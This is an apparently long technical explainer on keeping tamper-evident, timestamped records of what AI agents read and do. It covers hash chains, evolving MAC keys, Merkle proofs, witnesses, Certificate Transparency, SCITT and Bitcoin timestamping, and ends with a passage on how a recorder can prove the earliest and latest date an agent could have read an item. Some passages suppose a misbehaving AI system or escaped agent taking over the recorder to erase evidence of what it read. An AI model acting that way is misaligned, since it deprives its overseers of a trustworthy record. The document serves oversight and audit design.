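The same trick works on earlier entries, but the company must also update every entry that follows. Suppose it edits entry 3 and changes that entry's digest to the correct new value, 48b0. The check now passes entry 3 but fails at entry 4, which still gives the previous digest as c3d8. The company corrects that value, which changes entry 4's own digest to d17e, and then does the same for entry 5, whose digest becomes 6b7a. Entry 5 is the last entry, so the record now passes every test while showing that the assistant read about a catalogue.

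Recomputing the hashes requires no secret, since the formula is public, and the speed that makes a chain practical also lets a dishonest keeper rewrite it quickly. At AuditWeave's slowest measured rate, recomputing 2.7 million entries would take less than two minutes. Nakrani says that AuditWeave does not defend against a keeper who does this. AuditWeave's package page lists outside anchoring, which would defend against it, as a future plan.

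The only trace of the rewrite is the head, which has changed from 92e6 to 6b7a. Nobody else can detect the change if only the company ever had the old head. But if a customer, an auditor or a newspaper had 92e6 on the evening of 15 March, the company cannot produce any other record that matches it without finding a collision. An entry is therefore fixed only once someone other than the keeper has its digest or a later head.

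The timing of publication therefore matters. If the company publishes a head every Sunday night, it has nearly a week to alter the record of anything the system learned on Monday morning. The documentation of Arcaeon's *arcaeon-ledger*, another logging library, advises users to judge a record by the longest gap between published heads, not the average one. A company that usually publishes daily but skips a fortnight can change any entry from that fortnight until it publishes again.

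### Keys that the recorder erases after use

Between two published heads, an intruder or a misbehaving AI system that takes over the recorder could rewrite recent entries in the same way. Cryptographers found a partial defence in the 1990s. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee's work on the problem dates from 1997, and Ma and Tsudik credit them with first defining the protection such a log needs in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008). Schneier and Kelsey published a similar design in 1998. Bellare and Yee gave the idea a full mathematical treatment in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003).

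The defence adds a message authentication code, or MAC, to each entry. A MAC is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, and only someone with the key can make or check it. The recorder uses a different key for every entry and derives each one from the last:

```
zᵢ   = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)
kᵢ₊₁ = H("next key" ‖ kᵢ)
```

After writing entry i, the recorder computes the next key and permanently erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere has a copy of the first key, k₁, and can compute all the others from it.

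Suppose an intruder breaks into the recorder on 14 March, after entry 4. The recorder then holds only k₅. The intruder can compute k₆ and every later key but cannot run the hash function backwards to get k₃ or k₄. If the intruder edits entry 3 and recomputes the chain, the trusted machine will find that the MACs of entries 3 and 4 no longer match. An AI agent that escaped its isolation would face the same obstacle if it tried to remove evidence of what it had read that morning.

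Ma and Tsudik count 64 bytes of extra storage per entry for a 256-bit digest and a 256-bit MAC. That was a burden for the medical implants they had in mind, but it is small beside entries of 500 bytes or more.

Nothing protects the entries written after the break-in, because the intruder controls the recorder and has the current key. An entry is also unprotected if the break-in happens after the recorder writes it but before the recorder erases its key. Schneier and Kelsey add that a clever intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, to mislead investigators about when the break-in happened.

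Ma and Tsudik found two further weaknesses. The first is again that entries can be removed from the end of the log. An intruder who deletes entries 3 and 4 leaves a valid record of two entries. The intruder cannot write a new entry 3 without k₃, but a log that has stopped growing may not alarm anyone. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice missing entries the next time it was in contact with the recorder. Ma and Tsudik reply that it can do so only if it knows how many entries there should be. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the recorder writes a special closing entry when it finishes a log, which protects the log only once it is closed.

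The second weakness is that the trusted machine checks only the latest MAC. Schneier and Kelsey have an auditor send it only the latest digest and its MAC, because they reason that this MAC covers everything before it. But an intruder with k₅ can edit entry 3, recompute the chain, leave the old MACs on entries 3 and 4, and add an entry 5 with a valid MAC. The latest MAC then passes even though the MACs on entries 3 and 4 are wrong, so the trusted machine must check every MAC.

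Evolving keys do not restrain a keeper who once had the first key. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine that keeps the log either generates that key or receives it from the trusted machine, so whoever runs the log can copy it at the start. With that copy, the keeper can compute every later key, rewrite any entry and give it a valid MAC. The keeper also cannot prove that it made no copy. Evolving keys help protect the log against intruders and the AI system, but they add almost nothing to the plain chain in a dispute with the keeper.

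### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. This right seems to conflict with keeping a record that nobody can change without detection. Suppose Norbury's price list includes a sales representative's name and mobile number, and on 2 April she asks the company to delete them. If entry 1 contains the text of the price list, deleting that text breaks the chain there.

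The solution is to put only a digest in the chain, as Sharif's log format does. The company can then destroy the separately stored price list and leave entry 1 untouched. It adds entry 6, stating that it deleted the content of entry 1 on 2 April at the request of a person named in the list. The chain still passes its check and still shows that an item arrived on 9 March at 14:02.

Each row of the log in Kodathala's aiAuthZ has a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which covers the decision and digests of the content. The content, such as a user's message or a tool's output, is in separate encrypted columns that the row's hash does not cover. When the retention period ends, the software clears those columns, marks the rows as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event.

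Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key so that the encrypted text can't be read. AiAuthZ instead clears the encrypted text and keeps its master key, which also protects other data. Anyone with that key could therefore still read a backup made before the redaction. If each item had its own key, destroying that key would make every copy of the item unreadable, including those in backups.

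The keys must also be independent. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each event's key from a key for its batch, so deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key still exists. They warn that the batch key must be deleted too. But by their formula, anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key, so that secret would also have to be destroyed or replaced. A random key for each item, stored with the item's salt, avoids the problem.

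A dishonest keeper could use a privacy request as an excuse to destroy an inconvenient document. The deletion entry should therefore record why the document was deleted and who approved the deletion, but not who made the request. The GDPR also allows an organisation to keep data it needs for legal claims, so a keeper that deletes the disputed item during a lawsuit will have to explain why.

### Whether a leftover digest is personal data

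Erasure is complete only if the digest left in the chain is not itself personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, 7 July 2026). Many parties hold and extend a blockchain together, unlike a private hash chain, but the same definition of personal data applies to both.

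PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the guidelines treat a hash of personal data as personal data, and hashing without a salt as generally not enough. Someone with an unsalted digest of the representative's mobile number could soon work out the number by guessing. Kodathala describes aiAuthZ's digest of a message simply as a SHA-256 hash of its content. If the log uses the same digests, someone could also recover a short message by guessing, even after it has been deleted.

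The EDPB is more favourable to perfectly hiding commitments. A commitment is a value that fixes some content without disclosing it, and it is perfectly hiding if even someone with unlimited computing power could learn nothing about the content from it. Once the keeper has deleted both the content and the secret that opens the commitment, the commitment is useless.

A salted digest can come close to this standard if the salt is long enough. With a 128-bit salt, someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible salt with every plausible text, and would almost certainly find only one text that matches the digest. With a 512-bit salt, if SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 2^256 salts would produce a match for any given text, so even that search would reveal almost nothing. The longer salt takes up 48 more bytes per item, and the keeper deletes it along with the content.

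Destroying only the encryption key is weaker than deleting the encrypted text. According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*, the 2025 draft of the guidelines warned that even the best current encryption will become outdated. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* notes that the final version changed very little. The keeper should delete the encrypted text wherever it can and rely on destroying the key only for copies it cannot reach.

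No technique is guaranteed to be legal. Some respondents to the public consultation asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB's *Report on Public Consultation* (2026) lists such requests among the misinterpretations of its guidelines.

The answer may also depend on who has the digest. Under draft guidelines on anonymisation that the board published on the same day, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft takes account of a 4 September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice and was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). On this approach, a salted digest is personal data for a company that still has the price list and the salt,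 but may be anonymous for an outsider who has only the digest. Once the company has destroyed both the list and the salt, it has a good argument that the digest is anonymous for everyone.

That argument applies only to the digest. An entry also has plain-text fields, such as the writer, the time and the address of the page. If one of them contains the representative's name, the company cannot remove the name without breaking the chain. From the start, the recorder should use random identifiers in these fields instead of names and email addresses. The list that links the identifiers to people should be stored where the keeper can delete names from it.

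## Keeping the keeper from rewriting the record

A company can rewrite its whole chain unnoticed unless someone outside the company has an earlier head, which is the hash of the newest entry at that time. The company should therefore send its heads to outsiders as the record grows.

Each head should come with the number of entries it covers and the company's signature. The number lets the customer detect entries missing from the end of the record. The signature prevents the company from claiming later that the customer invented the head. If the company produces a record with a different head for the same number of entries, the customer can show anyone that the two contradict each other.

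### How long the keeper can still cheat

Suppose the company's AI system makes 3,000 entries an hour, and the company sends a customer the latest head every hour on the hour. The news page about Norbury arrives at 9:03 on 12 March. No outsider has a head that covers it until 10:00, so the company has 57 minutes to alter it. The company can also alter everything else recorded since 9:00, which just before 10:00 is nearly 3,000 entries. By 11:30 on 15 March, when the assistant pays the deposit, the customer has 74 heads that depend on the news page, and any one of them would expose a change.

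With a head every minute, the company could never rewrite more than about 50 entries. A year of hourly heads takes up about 280 kilobytes, not counting signatures, so storage is no obstacle.

An hour is often short enough, because the keeper rarely knows that soon which entries will embarrass it. But an hour is too long if the keeper knows immediately, as a company would if it heard a rival's secret. The keeper can also get more time by publishing late. Bindschaedler and colleagues list such delays among their system's limits and say that someone outside has to watch for them.

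### Building a Merkle tree

To check one entry against the head of a plain chain, the customer has to recompute every digest from that entry to the head, so the company must hand over all the later entries. In a record of a million entries, that means half a million entries on average, or 250 megabytes at 500 bytes each. The customer would also see a lot of the company's unrelated business.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest remains. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the tree to logs with an untrusted keeper. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million. They estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

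Here is the tree for a record of eight entries:

```
                      root
                /              \
           d1234                d5678
          /     \              /     \
       d12       d34        d56       d78
       / \       / \        / \       / \
     d1   d2   d3   d4    d5   d6   d7   d8
```

The recorder builds it from the bottom up:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives d1 to d8.
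2. It joins neighbouring digests and hashes each pair, which gives d12, d34, d56 and d78.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives d1234 and d5678.
4. It hashes the last pair, which gives the root.

The root depends on every entry and its position, so it can serve as the head.

The tree in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* adds a byte before each hash, 0 for an entry and 1 for a pair:

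```
d3  = H(0 ‖ entry 3)
d34 = H(1 ‖ d3 ‖ d4)
```

Without that byte, a dishonest keeper could join d3 and d4 and present the result as an entry, because its digest would be d34. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side of the tree holds the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the rest go on the right. With six entries, the root is the hash of d1234 and d56.

### Proving that an entry is included

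Suppose the customer has the root for all eight entries and wants proof that entry 3, the news page, is among them. The company sends the entry and three digests: d4, d12 and d5678. The customer then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get d3.
2. Hash d3 with d4 to get d34.
3. Hash d12 with d34 to get d1234.
4. Hash d1234 with d5678 and compare the result with the root.

If they match, the entry is in the record at that position. To pass off a different entry, the company would have to find a hash collision. The customer sees only digests of the other seven entries.

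Doubling the size of the record adds just one digest to the proof:

| Entries in the record | Digests in the proof | Size of the digests | Later entries needed with a plain chain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes | 500,000 |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes | 40,000,000 |

Crosby and Wallach's proofs are larger than the table suggests because they contain more than these digests.

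### Proving that a later record extends an earlier one

The customer also needs to know that the company has not changed old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the customer received a root when the record had six entries, and now receives the root for eight. The company sends d1234, d56 and d78, and the customer makes two checks:

1. Hash d1234 with d56. The result must equal the old root.
2. Hash d56 with d78 to get d5678, then hash d1234 with d5678. The result must equal the new root.

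If both checks pass, the first six entries are the same in both records. If the company had replaced the news page in between, the new tree would have a different d1234. The original value would fail the second check, and the new value would fail the first. To find one value that passes both, the company would need a collision.

By Laurie and colleagues' formula, such a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests for a million entries, or 672 bytes.

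The tree reduces the work of checking the record, but it does not stop the keeper from rewriting it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, software that records AI agents' actions on a user's own computer in a tree of this kind. Someone with full control of the computer can edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. PunkGo is not meant to defend against this attack, and Zhang lists sending roots to outsiders among the defences it would need to do so.

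### Forks

The customer can check only the heads it has received. Suppose the company keeps two versions of its record that are identical through entry 2. Entry 3 is the news page in the customer's version and a page about Norbury's new catalogue in the version for an outside auditor. The company adds every later entry to both versions and sends each party the heads and proofs for that party's version. Every proof is valid, so neither party notices anything wrong.

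If the company shows two parties different versions of the log, it has created a fork. To hide the fork, it must maintain both versions indefinitely, because no later head can extend both, and it must keep the two parties from ever comparing heads. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested forks at ten positions in a log. The hash chain and the Merkle tree revealed none of them, but comparison with roots already published on a blockchain revealed all ten.

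The simplest defence is for the customer and the auditor to exchange heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different digests are enough to prove the fork. If the numbers of entries differ, either party can ask the company for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce if the heads come from different branches.

Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that clients pass on each head as soon as they receive it. They stress that every head must have some chance of being checked, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular head can tamper with the entries it covers. In a private dispute, the customer may not know that the auditor exists, so neither would think to compare heads.

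### Witnesses

A witness compares heads on everyone's behalf. It stores the last head it signed for each record. The keeper must send a consistency proof from the old head with each new one, and the witness adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. The witness needs to see only heads and digests, so it can't check whether the entries are true or complete.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a record has only grown. But an honest witness will sign whichever branch of a fork it is shown first, so its signature does not rule out another branch. To rule that out, the people relying on the record should accept a head only if enough witnesses from an agreed list have signed it. With five witnesses, the choice looks like this:

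| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a fork | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

If a head needs signatures from three of five witnesses, the company can fork the record with the help of one dishonest witness. It shows one branch to two honest witnesses and the other branch to the other two, and the dishonest witness signs both, so each branch gets three signatures. In general, if a head needs *n* signatures from *m* witnesses, a fork needs at least 2*n* − *m* dishonest witnesses. Requiring four of five is sensible because it withstands two dishonest witnesses and still works when one witness is offline.

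The calculation fails if the customer and the auditor rely on different lists, because the company can then show a different branch to the witnesses on each list. It also fails if the witnesses are not independent. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing, but it treats TrustFabric, the team that operates them, as the single reputation behind the network. Five witnesses should therefore come from five organisations. None should be a subsidiary of the keeper, since, as Brömme notes, a log inside the operator's domain does not remove the need to trust the operator.

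Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys that can publish a new head, signed by witnesses, every second. Adding the log took fewer than 500 lines of code. In the first version, the operator could hide recent entries by showing an old head. Valsorda suggests preventing this by checking the times on the witnesses' signatures.

### Certificate Transparency

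The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain. If an authority makes a mistake or hackers take it over, it can issue a certificate to an impostor. The logs let domain owners look for certificates they never requested. A log returns a signed promise to include each certificate, and browsers can refuse certificates without such promises.

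The public logs can also be forked. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different clients different views, so people have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

One log forked by accident after Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority that also ran a log, reused the log's signing key for testing. According to Transparency.dev's history of the project, this was discovered in May 2016, and Izenpe was later disqualified as a log operator. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four of the fatal failures involved contradictory heads, and Ayer traces all four to operators' errors, such as a botched recovery and a test log connected to a live log's storage. Contradictory heads therefore prove that two histories exist, but not that anyone intended to deceive.

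A single wrong bit can also ruin a log whose keeper is honest. Andrew Ayer reported on a mailing list that one digest in the tree of the Yeti 2022 log differed by one bit from the correct value, probably because a cosmic ray caused a hardware error. No known entry has the wrong digest, and nobody can feasibly construct one, so the log can never again produce a full set of entries that matches its heads. A witness would not have noticed, because the tree kept growing consistently from the wrong digest. A recorder should therefore recompute the new digests from the stored entries before publishing a head.

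In six of the failures Ayer counts, a log never added a certificate it had promised to include. Ayer recommends that logs sign and store a head that covers the certificate before they return a promise. A recorder that issues receipts should follow the same rule.

Certificate Transparency is moving to a simpler design called Static CT, which lets a log keep its data in numbered files that never change instead of a database. Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 and write only to Static CT logs. DeBlasio's *Discussion* (November 2025) opened a debate about dropping Chrome's rule that every certificate needs a promise from at least one older log. The system still depends on few operators. The security newsletter publisher Feisty Duck reported that logs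 run by five organisations held the bulk of the world's certificates.

### The SCITT standard

A company that wants an outside log for the heads of its hash chains can now follow a published standard called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The IETF released Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026) in June as a standards-track document, so it has firmer status than the Internet-Drafts that describe logs for AI agents.

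In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof signed by the service, so anyone with the service's public key can check it offline. The standard's example receipt is for a log of eight statements and contains three digests, as does the proof for the news page. Birkholz and colleagues wrote SCITT for software suppliers, but the service does not need to interpret the statements it logs, so a keeper could register each head as a statement and give the receipts to its customers.

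The standard requires that the service's log only grows and never forks, but it doesn't specify how the service must ensure this. A customer should therefore ask whether the service has witnesses of its own. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. The companion document, Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (2026), defines how software communicates with such a service. It was still a draft in May 2026, so early users may have to change their software later.

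### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues send their heads to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Their Agent Flight Recorder puts every 100 events into a Merkle tree and hashes that tree's root together with the result for the previous batch:

```
Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)
```

Mₜ is the root of batch *t*, and Rₜ is the digest that goes on the blockchain with a pointer to the previous digest. Removing a whole batch breaks this outer chain. No event content leaves the company.

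The outer chain and the trees add almost nothing to the plain chain's typical time per event. The event that closes a batch takes longer, because preparing and signing the blockchain transaction takes about 30 milliseconds. The recorder could send the transaction in the background.

The trees have a weakness. If the number of events in a batch is not a power of two, as with 100, the software fills the gap by duplicating the last event. A batch with some events repeated at the end can therefore have the same root as the genuine batch. Checking the sequence numbers would reveal the repeats. Laurie and colleagues' tree needs no duplicates.

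To estimate the cost, Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied the computing they used by assumed prices. Publishing a digest came to about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches. For a system that makes 3,000 entries an hour, those prices give these annual costs:

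| Heads published | Entries the keeper can still rewrite | Rollup, per year | Ethereum, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Up to 72,000 | $0.84 | $2,500 |
| Hourly | Up to 3,000 | $20 | $60,000 |
| Every minute | Up to 50 | $1,200 | $3.6 million |

These prices assume that one ether, Ethereum's currency, costs $2,500, and real fees vary widely. Even at ten times the price, publishing a head every hour on a rollup would cost about $200 a year.

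Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim for completeness, since an action can bypass the recorder. They suggest running the recorder's gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this. It would make the recorder harder to bypass.

### A blockchain or a few witnesses

For Bindschaedler and colleagues, the main advantage of a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute don't have to have agreed on a referee beforehand. This matters when a dispute involves a stranger. Tristan Buckmaster could not have helped choose OpenAI's witnesses before he knew there would be a dispute, and he might not have trusted the ones OpenAI chose.

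A blockchain still requires trust in the people who run it. Enough of them must be honest to prevent anyone from rewriting or blocking its entries. Many rollups depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator has an outage, new heads are delayed, although users can usually bypass it by submitting directly to Ethereum. Outsiders must also know which blockchain account belongs to the keeper. Otherwise the keeper could fork the record, publish each branch from a different account, and give each party a different address. The keeper should therefore announce its account publicly before any dispute begins.

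Witnesses are faster than a blockchain because they can sign within about a second, whereas a blockchain entry is secure only once the network treats it as final. Witnesses also charge no transaction fees, though a company may have to pay organisations to act as witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested only the blockchain, so their figures do not show which option is cheaper overall.

Neither option exposes the content of entries, but both can reveal how busy the system is. A witness needs the number of entries to check a consistency proof. On a blockchain, anyone can count the batches and, at 100 events per batch, work out the total. The keeper can hide the total from the public by publishing at fixed times and leaving out the number of entries, and can give the signed number to its customers privately.

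For a company whose likely opponents are its own customers and suppliers, five independent witnesses and a four-signature rule are the better choice, with a new head every minute or less. If strangers may also dispute the record, the company should add a daily head on a rollup, which would cost less than a dollar a year by the estimate above. The witnesses leave the company little time to cheat, and even if they later collude with it, they cannot replace anything the blockchain already covers.

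## Proving that something was known by a certain date

A record that nobody can rewrite may still contain false dates, because whoever keeps the record sets the clock. In *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that*, the developer Sahir demonstrated this with Sasana, an open-source library that keeps hash-chained logs of AI sessions. Sahir wrote a session in 2026 and dated every entry 1 January 2020. The library's own check reported "INTACT", with no errors.

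The false dates had not changed since the software hashed them, so the chain was intact. The check labeled the session "non-authoritative evidence", but a reader who looks only at the result could easily miss the label. Ruling out backdating requires dates that come from someone other than the record's keeper.

### Linking requests so that the service cannot backdate

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a digital equivalent of the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make it hard to insert a page later. A service that kept a dated copy of every document would be the obvious substitute, but it could read the documents, would need room for all of them, and might lose or misdate some. It could also help a dishonest client by recording a false date.

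If the client sends only a digest, the service cannot read the document and has little to store. If the service signs the digest together with the time and returns the result, the client can spot a mistake immediately, and the service needs no archive. A dishonest service could still sign a false date.

To prevent that, Haber and Stornetta linked the requests. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla send digests to the service, in that order:

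1. The service sends Ann a signed certificate with her digest, the time and details of the request before hers.
2. It sends Ben a certificate with his digest, the time and a copy of Ann's digest and time. It also tells Ann that Ben came next.
3. It sends Carla a certificate that contains Ben's details, and tells Ben that Carla came next.

Anyone who doubts Ann's date can ask Ben for his certificate and look for her digest in it. To insert a document for Dan between Ann's and Ben's later, the service would have to add Dan's digest to the certificate Ben already has. The service cannot postdate a document either, because a certificate with tomorrow's date must contain details of the requests that arrive just before it tomorrow, which the service does not have yet.

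Haber and Stornetta concede that one attack remains. The service could invent a series of clients who vouch for one another, and make it so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up before checking them all.

Their second scheme avoids a central service. A public formula uses the document's digest to determine which other users must date and sign it. If one user in ten is corrupt and twenty must sign, a forger would have to try about 10^20 versions of the document to find one whose required signers were all corrupt.

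*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) addresses the problem of the invented clients by combining a day's digests in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. A challenger then needs only a short proof linking the document to the printed root. Libraries keep old newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, later printed its digests in the *New York Times*.

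The keeper of a knowledge record does not need to stamp every entry, because a stamp on a head dates everything the head covers. Haber and Stornetta suggested a similar approach for businesses, which could add each document's digest to a daily log and stamp only the log.

### Signed timestamps under RFC 3161

The usual standard for timestamp authorities is RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. For a knowledge record, it works like this:

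1. The recorder sends the authority its latest head, the name of the hash function and a fresh random nonce.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It learns nothing about the entries.
3. The authority signs a token that contains the digest, the time on its own clock, a unique serial number and the nonce. The token does not identify the recorder.
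4. The recorder checks the signature, the digest and the nonce. The nonce shows that the token is a fresh reply and not a copy of an old one. The recorder also checks that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.
5. Years later, an auditor recomputes the head from the record, compares it with the digest in the token and checks the signature.

The auditor can do all this offline if the keeper saved the authority's certificate and the list of revoked certificates with the token.

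A token can also include the accuracy of its time. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline of one second or better. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, their times must differ by more than two seconds to show which came first. An authority can also guarantee that the times on its own tokens are in the right order, whatever their accuracy.

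Sahir used such a token to fix the problem in Sasana. The library hashes the first entry of a session and sends the digest to Freetsa, a free authority in Würzburg, Germany. The library then adds the token to that entry and hashes the entry again. Every later entry chains from the second digest, so nobody can swap the token without breaking the chain.

This protects less than it appears to, because the token is at the start of the session. In Sahir's test, the token shows that the first entry existed by 15:21:55 on 18 June 2026, and that the later entries were written after that, because they depend on the token. But it doesn't show how long after. A keeper could open a hundred sessions on 18 June, collect a token for each, and a year later fill one with entries dated 18 June. A second token over the last entry would expose this, because it would be dated a year later.

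Sahir also describes two weaknesses in how the library handles tokens. If the authority is unreachable, the session goes ahead without a token and the check marks the token test as skipped, so a keeper who doesn't want a token can block the connection. The library's own check compares only the digests, so a token with the right digest and a forged signature would pass. Sahir uses OpenSSL, a standard cryptography toolkit, to check the signature.

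### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps replaces the authority with the Bitcoin blockchain. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, announced its public test version in 2016. Stamping a head takes these steps:

1. The recorder sends the head to an aggregation server.
2. Every second, the server puts all the digests it has received into a Merkle tree. It sends the root to a calendar server, which promises to get it into Bitcoin and to keep the proof. The recorder has an incomplete proof after about a second.
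3. The calendar server combines the roots it has collected and puts a single digest into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A Bitcoin miner includes the transaction in a block. The block's header is only 80 bytes long, but it contains the root of a tree of all the block's transactions and the approximate time.
5. A few hours after the request, the recorder downloads the rest of the proof, which leads from its head to the block header.

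An auditor repeats the hashing in the proof and compares the result with the block header, using any copy of the Bitcoin blockchain.

One transaction can cover any number of files, so stamping is free for users. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Todd stamped all 750 million of the archive's files this way.

OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four free calendar servers, which rely on donations. If a calendar disappears before the recorder has downloaded the rest of the proof, that stamp may be lost. Todd's software therefore uses two calendars by default, and the recorder should complete its proofs as soon as it can.

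The methods differ in precision, speed and whom one has to trust:

| | RFC 3161 | OpenTimestamps | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | About a second | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day | A day |
| Delay | Usually seconds | About a second for a promise, a few hours for the full proof | Until the next edition |
| Who must be honest | The authority, and anyone who can use its key | Most of Bitcoin's mining power | The newspaper, and the libraries that keep it |

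In the dispute over Norbury Castings, the purchasing assistant fetched the news page three days before it paid the deposit, so any of the three methods would work. If it had fetched the page only an hour before paying, OpenTimestamps would be too imprecise. A keeper can easily use both electronic methods, relying on the authority for precision and on Bitcoin in case the authority is later discredited or loses its key.

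### A timestamp gives only the latest possible date

If an authority timestamps a head at 10:00, every entry the head covers existed by 10:00, but any of them could be years older. Haber and Stornetta therefore say that a timestamp is generally evidence only that a document has not been backdated.

A timestamp shows that an item existed by a certain date, which is enough for someone who claims priority. If Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had timestamped their Euler proof on 15 August, they could show that it existed by then. A company accused of copying instead needs to show that it did not have an item before some date. A timestamp does not show this, because the company can timestamp an old item today.

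Che, Du and Gao (2026), in *TimeMark*, raise a similar problem with text that language models write. Timestamping a saved file proves that the file existed at that time, but the model may have written the text much earlier. The model's provider could put the date into the text as a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, but Che and colleagues point out that the provider could also create a watermark with an old date. They propose keeping secret keys that change over time in secure hardware under a regulator's supervision, so that the provider cannot recover a past key, though everyone then has to trust the regulator. Recording each output as the model produces it also narrows the gap between when the text was written and the date that can be proved, as long as the record's keeper does not delay the entry.

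A stamped digest also does not prove that whoever stamped it had the document. Suppose Buckmaster and Alpöge had published the digest of their proof on 15 August. A rival could have copied the digest into its own record and stamped it that evening without having seen the proof. Once the proof was public, the rival could use the genuine August stamp to claim it had had the proof since then. To prevent this, the recorder should hash the keeper's name together with the salt and the content. Nobody can compute that digest without the content, and a digest copied from another keeper would cover that keeper's name instead of the rival's.

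### Fresh public values give an earliest date

A photograph of a hostage with today's newspaper cannot have been taken last week, because nobody knew then what would be on the front page. Bayer and colleagues apply the same principle to documents. An author can show that a document was created after some moment by including something that nobody could have predicted before then.

Software can use a randomness beacon, a public service that releases an unpredictable number at regular intervals. The standards body NIST runs one that publishes a signed value every minute. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block would also work, though blocks arrive about ten minutes apart. Here is how a recorder might use the beacon and a timestamp authority together:

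```
09:00   entry 4120: the beacon value released at 09:00
09:03   entry 4121: the news page about Norbury
09:04   entry 4122: the assistant's summary of the page
09:05   the authority stamps the head
```

Entry 4121 depends on the beacon value through the chain, so the recorder cannot have written it before 09:00. The stamped head depends on entry 4121, so the recorder cannot have written the entry after 09:05. An outsider can establish both limits without relying on the keeper's clock. If the recorder repeats the beacon and stamping steps every five minutes, an outsider can date every entry to a window of about five minutes.

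The earliest date depends on the honesty of the beacon's operator, who could give a favoured party the values in advance. A recorder that enters both a NIST value and a Bitcoin block hash relies much less on any one operator.

The window shows when the recorder wrote the entry, which may be long after the system learned the item. Suppose the assistant first read the news page on 9 March, through a browser that the recorder did not monitor. The company then has the assistant fetch the page again on 12 March and records it between a fresh beacon value and a stamp. The window is correct, and the chain and signatures are valid. But the record makes it look as if the assistant did not know that the supplier had closed when it placed the order on 10 March, although it did.

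Haber and Stornetta describe an exception in which timestamping is part of the event itself. In their example, a telephone switch cannot put through a call until it has linking information from the previous one, so no call can be dated earlier or later than it happened. A gateway that records each page in the chain before the model can read it comes close to this. The record shows when the model first had access to a page, provided that pages cannot reach the model any other way.

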